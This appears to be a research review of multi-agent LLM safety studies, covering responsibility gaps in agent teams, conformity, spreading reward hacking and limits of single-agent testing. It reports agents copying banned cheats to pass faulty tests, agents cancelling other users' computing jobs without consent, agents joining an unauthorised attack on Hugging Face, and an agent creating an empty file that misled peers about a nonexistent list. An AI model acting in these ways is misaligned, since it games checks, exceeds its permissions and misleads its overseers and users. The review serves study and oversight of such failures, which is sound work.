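One of the software jobs was to build a program that recommends news articles. In one run, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of a single agent's. This looks more like a coordination error than a lower ethical standard.

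The gap varies by model and task. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap for GPT-4.1, which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, or for GPT-5 mini, whose agents often failed to format their emails correctly. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting jobs and on one software job but was unchanged on the news job.

### Checks that no agent makes

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) ran both software jobs with five Claude models to find the cause of the gap. In the other job, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one $500.

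No program can meet both targets. The test has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. Treating 14 patients costs $990 per patient on average and treating 15 costs $1,025, so a program that stays within budget can catch at most half of the cases. The safety score is the share of cases caught. A program that treats everyone would score 100%, so the score reflects which target the agents favoured as well as how good their program was. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent sees the whole problem.

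In the basic team, a manager splits the job into eight parts and gives each to a different coder. The agents can't message one another. The researchers compared this team with two baselines, a single agent and a single agent whose instructions also said it was responsible for safety. They wanted remedies to bring the team's score into the range set by these baselines. The second baseline helps rule out remedies that work only by reminding agents about safety.

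With Mythos Preview, the team's safety score on the sepsis job was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 points with the other two models. On the news job, scored by the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 points with Mythos Preview to 17 points with another model. A model's result on one job therefore did not reliably predict its result on the other.

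To find out why, the researchers had a language model check every transcript for whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. On average across the five models, some agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the basic team's sepsis runs. When agents did notice it, they were less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Some said another agent should deal with it, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

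Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. The gap fell to 3.9 points when the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for 84% of it.

That figure does not isolate a causal effect, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not assign them to check or fix anything. Well over half of the drop came from the last behaviour, trying to fix the harm, which is very close to the outcome. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

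On the news job, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis gap well but the news gap poorly. How teams divided the news job may matter more. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, single agents usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on the model alone.

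### Giving one agent the job of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Mutual review did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, nor did telling coders to report concerns to the manager.

Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for making the finished program safe and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and gave it to every coder. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

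| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis job and from the safety lead on the news job could be due to chance. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, though on the news job it did not fully close the gap with Opus 4.6.

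The lead and the document seem to help in different ways. On the sepsis job, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but 6% of the document's. The document probably made each coder more cautious about its own part.

On the ten consulting jobs, adding an ethics lead with authority over a team of Opus 4.1 agents raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Adding a safety document as well raised it further.

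A safety lead also spares the other agents from watching one another, which can reduce a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (*Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, 2026) had four agents play a cooking game in which one sometimes worked against the team. The others named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes. Stronger instructions to identify who was causing problems helped with the hardest kind of culprit, but cut the output of teams without a culprit by 37.5%.

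### A shared budget that no agent manages

Responsibility can also lapse when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource, comparing a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. The table shows results for teams whose agents could exchange messages. The clinic figures are success rates, and the others are percentages of the best possible result.

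| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

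With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 agents per team to 1.6. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents fell from 82% to 25%, but the number that acted rose slightly, from about 3.3 per team to 4. The larger teams had different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole change.

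At the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, and some gave the relevant facts over several calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had learned all the facts. The main problem was that no agent then moved a routine appointment to make room. When the researchers told every agent to do this and to book before ending the call, the team's overall success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is higher than the coordinator's rate, but the coordinator appears to have run without those instructions.

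Agents can also act too freely. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes in which agents did this usually had better overall results than other episodes of the same scenario, so a group score can reward behaviour that the affected users would object to.

Adding a lead to the Claude teams improved their use of the computing budget at every team size. In the group orders, however, agents often checked out before reading a message with the special request, and letting only a lead check out worked about as well as rerunning the episode. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun.

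### One accepted cheat

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads, using six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned code written specially to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

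When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the automatic check had accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Peer influence explains only part of that difference. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

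A better estimate comes from an experiment in which Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and the effects were still very large. When the record held one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it held none. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%.

Vaid also ran a version of the source test, in which all 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's work and 72 of 84 copied it when it was shown as their own earlier attempt. Who had really written the code made a much bigger difference than whose work it was said to be. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Copying a cheat differs from conformity on factual questions, because the agent learns from the example how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

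### What rejections and warnings change

Agents copied cheats less often when the record showed that the check had rejected them, but most still did so. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these attempts also cheated. That experiment had no control group, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

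The habit partly carried over to new work. When agents moved on to another problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 agent sessions, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

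Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. In the networks, these warnings held the cheating rate at 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

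### Which agents copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But the ranking of companies differs in other experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat and showed the resulting code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. However, GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of cases where its first attempt failed and it received the test results.

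The two experiments may disagree partly because the cheats took different forms. To cheat, Vaid's agents had to write code that the instructions explicitly banned. The cheat in Hu and colleagues' experiment was a configuration file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, so some models may have copied it without recognising what it did. The experiments also used different versions of Claude.

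A bad example matters less when agents already cheat often. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that included 60 teams of models from different companies. The cheating rate was 60.0% with a silent peer, 65.0% with an honest one and 71.7% with one that cheated. The experiment found no clear sign that cheating spread among the other agents, but they rarely posted messages, so it had little chance to spread.

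### From planted cheats to deployed teams

The rates in these experiments do not reliably predict rates in deployed teams, because the researchers built the temptation to cheat into the tasks. The sepsis targets could not all be met at once, and every problem in Vaid's experiments had a test that agents could pass only by cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is unknown how often agents in ordinary use meet such a test or start cheating without an example.

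The comparisons within each experiment are more useful because both groups faced the same temptation. They show that dividing a job can remove a check that a single agent would have made, and that an accepted violation can change how later agents behave. Deployed teams also divide jobs and share records of accepted work, but they may have human reviewers and hidden tests that would stop some of these failures. They may also run for much longer, which would give a bad example more time to spread.

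Some evidence comes from a real attack in July 2026 by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that, in a typical case, an agent came across an unauthorised message board used by other agents and then joined in. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, counts this among three recent incidents in which it mattered that several agents were involved. The pattern resembles imitation, but there was no control group, so we can't tell how many of the agents would have attacked without the message board.

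## Whether more capable models conform less

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, and 98% of the server fights between Claude Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. Such results raise the hope that teams will stop failing as models improve. To test this for conformity, researchers would need to measure whether more capable models are more likely to keep an initially correct answer when other agents disagree, on questions of equal difficulty. Few experiments come close to doing this, and hardly any of them used current models.

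### How a lower flip rate can mislead

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions alone, then again after seeing peers who are all wrong. The figures are invented:

| Questions | Weaker model: right alone | Weaker model: gave up | Stronger model: right alone | Stronger model: gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 600 | 120 (20%) | 780 | 39 (5%) |
| 200 hard | 60 | 30 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
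| All 1,000 | 660 | 150 (22.7%) | 880 | 89 (10.1%) |

The stronger model's overall conformity rate was less than half the weaker one's, but all of the improvement came from easy questions. On hard questions, both models switched away from half of their right answers.

Counting every changed answer is even more misleading, because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct. If two models each accept 60% of valid corrections, one that starts with 40 wrong answers will make 24 good changes and one that starts with 10 will make six. The second model will seem more resistant to correction, even though both accept valid corrections at the same rate.

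More capable models may have more reason to conform, because their peers may be more capable too. Suppose an agent and its two peers are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. When both peers disagree with the agent, it has a 30% chance of being right. If all three are right 90% of the time, that chance is only 10%, so agents in the stronger team should yield more readily. Models seem to respond to the quality of their peers. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) varied the size of the models that argued for wrong answers and found that more capable opponents did more damage.

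Researchers can match difficulty by comparing models on questions that both answered correctly alone, or on questions about which each model was equally unsure. The second test is stricter because it shows whether a stronger model conforms less for any reason other than being more confident. For a fixed job, a designer may need only the conformity rate without matching for difficulty. But people tend to give better models harder jobs, where the models again face questions they are unsure about.

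### Size, accuracy and generation

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. When seven peers were wrong and there were no group labels, the two smallest models gave up 27.8% of their right answers, the six medium ones 10.4%, and the four with at least 27 billion parameters 7.1%. Much of the 27.8% is due to Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time across all the tasks, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

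Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. Larger models were indeed more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.95). But when models answered without reasoning first, neither size (−0.47) nor accuracy (−0.45) significantly predicted conformity, and 12 models are too few to settle the question. More accurate models also did not conform significantly less when models were compared within each task (+0.15), which is the closest thing to matching for difficulty.

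Larger models made better use of a peer that answered correctly. When one of the seven peers gave the right answer, all four of the largest models conformed slightly less, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly stopped conforming only as the peers giving the wrong answer came close to being a minority.

Hussain and Nielbo's study of 23 models separates size from accuracy better. On MMLU, more accurate models conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters a model used for each word had almost no correlation with conformity (+0.01). The pattern was similar on the harder GPQA, but on SimpleQA the correlation with accuracy was weak (−0.17). The MMLU correlation was still −0.62 after the removal of answers that a single wrong peer could overturn, many of which were presumably lucky guesses. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation,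 but the models may still differ in how sure they are of the remaining answers.

Their results for individual models show that a newer generation doesn't always resist better:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.4% | 23.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.7% | 42.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 9.2% | 38.9% | 68.3% |

The figures are the percentage of its right answers that each model changed to its peers' wrong one. Qwen improved greatly between generations, but Gemma did not. Yi-1.5-34B, which dates from 2024, had the lowest percentage on MMLU, at 1.8%.

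Ni and Zou also found no simple relationship between capability and conformity. Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 8% of questions and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B on 39%, though each model had a different set of questions.

Two benchmarks do show larger models resisting their peers more. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B kept a right answer under both the Trust and Doubt protocols 19.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for Qwen2-72B. In these protocols, the peers' reliability changes at the last question. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest in which software builds each question around the model's own first answer. Scripted peers either support that answer or oppose it, sometimes with the wrong option that the model finds most plausible. The prompt also includes a history of earlier rounds, in which each peer agreed with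 the model between 0% and 100% of the time.

Resistance in KAIROS rose from 67.2% to 74.1% between the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 64.1% to 68.1% between two small Llama models. These rates overstate how well the models withstood opposition because they include questions on which peers supported the right answer. Song and colleagues also measured each model's confidence, but they classified its answers as high or low confidence relative to other answers in the same dataset, so the comparison by size doesn't match models on how sure they were. The later published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, gives size a central role and reports that larger models also benefit from instructions meant to make them more independent.

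Peers also had more influence if they had agreed with the model before. When peers proposed a plausible wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its right answer 54.0% of the time if they had always agreed with it, and 67.5% of the time if they had always disagreed. Past agreement is a poor guide to whether a peer is reliable, because a peer that makes the same mistakes as the model will also agree with it.

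The best evidence on models at the edge of their ability comes from a study by Bellina and colleagues. According to Soffer and colleagues, the study found that larger models that work with images conformed less than small ones on simple tasks but were just as vulnerable on tasks they could barely do. The invented table shows the same pattern.

### What reasoning changes

In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to reason before answering halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also strengthened the link between ability and conformity. Larger models now conformed significantly less (a correlation of −0.78), and so did more accurate models within the same task (−0.42). A model that can work out the answer has its own reasoning to weigh against its peers' claim, and a more capable model can presumably work out more answers.

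Reasoning also reduced the influence of group labels but did not eliminate it. Models that reasoned followed a wrong majority from their own group 8.1% of the time and one from the other group 5.6% of the time, a significant difference. Without reasoning, the gap was about nine percentage points. Soffer and colleagues write that the majority's group no longer mattered when models reasoned, but they base this on comparing each kind of majority with an unlabelled one, and neither differed significantly from it.

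The majority was always wrong in this experiment, so the results don't show whether reasoning also makes models reject valid corrections. Reasoning did have that effect in some of the experiments where peers were correct.

Reasoning also complicates comparisons between generations, since many newer models reason by default. Hussain and Nielbo turned reasoning off where they could, but gpt-oss-20b always reasons, which may help explain why it gave up only 5.1% of its right answers on MMLU. None of these studies tested one frontier model on the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort, which would separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models.

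### Do stronger models also stop listening?

Across the models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, resistance on MMLU rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.67) while receptivity fell (−0.42). Receptivity fell less strongly with accuracy on GPQA, and that fall could be due to chance once they allowed for differences in the models' architecture. The fall in receptivity may come partly from the questions, because a strong model's few remaining mistakes are often on questions with a very tempting wrong answer, and such mistakes are hard to correct.

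The benchmark by Weng and colleagues gives both rates for models of different sizes. Six peers agreed on the answer each time:

| Model | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% | 27.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% | 9.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% | 21.2 |
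| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% | −3.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2.8 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% | 19.0 |

Qwen2-7B copied its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2-72B accepted far fewer corrections but was much better at telling good ones from bad. In all three families, the gap between how often a model accepted a right answer from its peers and how often it gave up its own right answer grew with size, so larger models were more selective as well as less easily swayed. Llama3.1-405B even accepted more corrections than the 70-billion-parameter version while losing about as many right answers. This is encouraging, though the models are old and the benchmark lacks a control without peers.

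Training can change the balance without changing a model's size. When Song and colleagues trained their models to reproduce correct answers, resistance fell by about 16 points and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by about 7. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, also raised corrections but kept resistance within one point of its original level. After reinforcement learning, the models scored higher with peers present than they had before, although for many of them the presence of peers also reduced accuracy by more.

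*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that more certain models were not necessarily harder to influence either. Results depended more on which model made the final judgement than on which model tried to persuade it, so a designer may gain more from choosing the deciding agent carefully than from choosing its advisers.

### Current models and answers they find plausible

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) includes the most recent models. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, filled a blank in each of ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. Each model then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked its less preferred word.

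One sentence described hikers who had heard of a ______ view from a summit. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it never picked "spectacular" over "breathtaking". After two participants chose "spectacular", it picked that word 99% of the time. It never switched to "obstructed", no matter how many participants chose it.

This pattern held for all six models. With ten participants, their choices moved by an average of 49 percentage points towards a word they already sometimes used, 30 points towards a close synonym they had not used, and not at all towards a word with a very different meaning. The shift towards words they already sometimes used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

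These shifts don't measure resistance, because "spectacular" isn't wrong, and following other people's choice between two good words may be sensible. But the experiment shows that current models can be very easy to move between answers they find plausible, and a hard factual question often has several of those. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that someone could exploit this by leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps, though they didn't test whether that works.

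Questions of values and social norms have no agreed answer either, and results on them conflict. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity to social norms was 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 92% for the less capable Llama 3.3 70B, and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), more capable models were better at keeping their own moral judgement in a group of four. A model's capability therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond to peers on such questions.

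### One lying scout among four

Anthropic's lying-scout experiment was closer to a test of judging a source than of withstanding a majority. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and the listener had no warning in its instructions that a source might be unreliable.

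Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Suppose the south road allows 35 km/h, and two scouts report 30 km/h on the north road while the liar reports 60. A listener that averages all three reports gets 40 and takes the slower north road. A listener that discards the liar's report gets 30 and correctly goes south.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. In every scenario tested, newer Claude models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing the liar from the start. As the liar lied more often, routing accuracy stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5 but fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models.

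The decline is more informative than the final gap, because a model that was bad at choosing routes would score poorly even with honest scouts. The decline suggests that Mythos 5 was much better at noticing or discounting false reports. But three of the four scouts were honest, so an agent that always sided with the majority would also have rejected many of the false reports. A version with two or three liars who agreed with each other would show whether the model was judging how reliable each scout was or just following the majority.

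Mythos 5 also did best at hidden profiles, where simply being more suspicious would have made it do worse. Doing better at both is evidence of better judgement, though different skills may explain the two results.

### Different answers for different failures

On questions of fact, a more accurate model usually abandons fewer correct answers under pressure to conform than a weaker model does on the same test, especially if it reasons first. Most of that advantage may come from broader knowledge. There is little evidence that the more accurate model conforms less when both are equally uncertain, so designers should still expect conformity on questions near the limit of the agents' abilities.

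The evidence that more capable models do better is stronger for detecting unreliable peers, but it comes from one company's models facing one liar. Pooling facts also improved sharply with Mythos 5, though groups of Mythos 5 agents still did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

Safe conduct shows no clear trend with capability. Srinivasan and colleagues tested models on two jobs, and the model with the largest safety gap on one had the smallest on the other. A model that resists false claims won't necessarily check a team's work for harm.

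In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would ask several current frontier models the same hard factual questions, with correct peers in some runs, wrong peers in others, and no peers in a control. They could then compare answers that were equally uncertain at the start, and repeat the test at different levels of reasoning effort. Hidden-profile and lying-scout tests on the latest GPT and Gemini models would show whether Anthropic's results extend beyond Claude.

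## How far tests of single agents predict a team's behaviour

Developers mostly test a model as one agent working alone, but customers may then run many copies of it together. Testing an agent alone can show how it handles a user's request or a tool, but not how it reacts when three other agents agree on a mistake or when another agent has changed a file it needs.

Tests of single agents could miss unsafe team behaviour even if they covered every request a user might make. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input when they run alone, yet unsafe together. Suppose one agent in the bicycle company deletes any file labelled "obsolete", and another puts that label on any file that nobody has opened for a year. Alone, the first agent finds no labels and the second deletes nothing, but together they delete the tax records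 because nobody has opened them for a year.

### Writing the peers' messages by hand

An agent responds only to what is in its prompt, so a tester can simulate its colleagues by writing the prompt that a team would have produced. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the strong claim that a language model behaves the same when tested alone as in a population if it gets the same prompt, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory. The study measures how an agent's decision to share a post depends on how many contacts it has and how many of them have already shared it.

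Most of the conformity experiments described earlier use scripted peers. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute recommended such tests in their July 2025 report, but they warn that social pressure in real use may be subtler and that the right answer may be less clear.

Scripted peers, though, don't react to the agent's answer as real ones would. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly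 told them it didn't exist.

A tester who asked Claude alone to find a list that didn't exist might have seen it create the empty file. That would have looked like a minor error, and the test would not have shown that the file would mislead other agents for days.

### Two words and five rounds of memory

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how a group's choice differs from its members' preferences. They used a naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five encounters and no information about the rest of the group. The game ends when the group agrees on a word or after 1,000 rounds.

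The agents in each group ran on one of four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. Flint and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and defined an agent's individual bias as its preference before its first encounter.

In groups of 24, interaction often strengthened the agents' individual biases. But some groups strongly favoured one word when their members had started with no preference, and others settled on the word their members had initially favoured less. The four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

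Group size mattered too. With the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o agents converged on "African" 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100, and essentially always in groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of at least six, so a test with five agents would have predicted the wrong word for a team of six.

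Individual bias predicts a group's choice better in small groups than in large ones. In a small group, a word that takes an early lead by chance quickly fills most agents' memories, and the first choices depend on individual bias. In large groups the effects of chance average out, and the result depends on how agents respond to a history of matches and mismatches. A simple theory with fixed individual biases predicts only that groups will strengthen them. Phi-4 came closest to this theory but departed strongly from it on five of the 11 pairs.

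These results seem to count against single-agent tests, but Flint and colleagues produced most of them from single-agent tests. An encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. They recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in every one of these states, then used the probabilities to simulate whole populations. The simulations closely matched runs in which the models themselves played the game.

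Testing one agent therefore did predict the group's behaviour, provided the tests covered every memory the agent could have. The usual test covers only the empty memory. Covering them all quickly becomes impossible as the number of words grows. With ten words instead of two, there would be more than ten billion possible memories, and agents that write freely to each other have far more.

Flint and colleagues stress that they studied bias within a game, not departures from human values. In a version where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups were again more predictable, but the researchers have not yet fully tested whether groups in this version reverse individual preferences.

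### How a population leaves the view its members prefer

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues used a simpler set-up to find a general rule. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights and pizza versus pasta. In a typical simulation, 50 agents each held one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory and did not see its own previous opinion.

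Let m be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference, with a positive value favouring A.

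Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent whose peers are evenly split will then choose A 69% of the time. The table shows what happens as B becomes more common:

| Agents holding B now | Chance that the next agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 96% |

If 70% of agents hold B, slightly fewer than 70% of new choices go to B, so its share tends to shrink. If 75% hold B, its share tends to grow. The tipping point is just above 71%. Above that point, the population settles with about 94% of agents holding B, even though each agent would usually choose A if its peers were evenly split.

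A population can stay in the view its members like less if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh reverses tanh. With β = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. In other words, if agents with evenly split peers choose A more than about 74% of the time, a majority for B won't last. Small errors in measuring one agent can therefore reverse the forecast for the group.

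The condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model tested, and 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the condition by running ten simulations for each of 20 pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents holding the less preferred view. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed with that view from those where it returned to the preferred one.

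Temporarily adding agents that always make the same choice can have the same effect as a bad start. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, adding about 20 agents that always choose B to a group of 50 would be enough to switch it from A to B, and the group would stay with B after the added agents left. De Marzo and colleagues saw this with Gemma, where 35 such agents permanently moved a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". But even 225 failed to produce a lasting change when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels.

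De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a safe population. But they call a population "misaligned" whenever it holds the opposite view from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split, and that view could be a harmless preference, such as liking pasta. The experiment may also exaggerate conformity, because agents could not see their own earlier opinions, and Ni and Zou found that hiding these can make models give in much more often.

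As in the naming game, tests of one agent predicted the population well once they included peers. But the tests have to match the team closely, because changing the prompt's wording moved some opinion pairs across the boundary, and agents' own preferences tended to weaken as the list of peers grew from 20 to 500. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) uses recorded runs to check forecasts of single opinion changes separately from forecasts of collective outcomes. Developers who replace agents with a formula should run both checks.

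### Testing the whole team

When a team's possible histories are too numerous to list, the alternative is to run the team. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise assembling all the agents as they will run in deployment, in a closed environment, and letting them interact for many rounds. Their two reports describe several methods, each with its own blind spot:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
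|---|---|---|
| One agent with invented peer answers | How much agreement makes it drop a correct answer | How its reply affects its peers |
| Simulation of the whole team | How errors spread and behaviour changes over time | Failures caused by details that the simulation leaves out |
| Deliberate faults, such as a corrupted message or a missing agent | Whether the team contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers | Faults that nobody thought to introduce |
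| Comparison with one agent or a human team | Whether the team does better | Why it does better or worse |
| Small pilot in real use | How the team copes with real users and data | Problems that the extra human supervision prevents |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures and gradual decline | Harm that happens before anyone notices |

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then expanding both as confidence grows. This limits the damage from early mistakes. But the naming game shows that a result from five agents may not hold for six, so developers should repeat the tests at each new size, including the one they plan to deploy.

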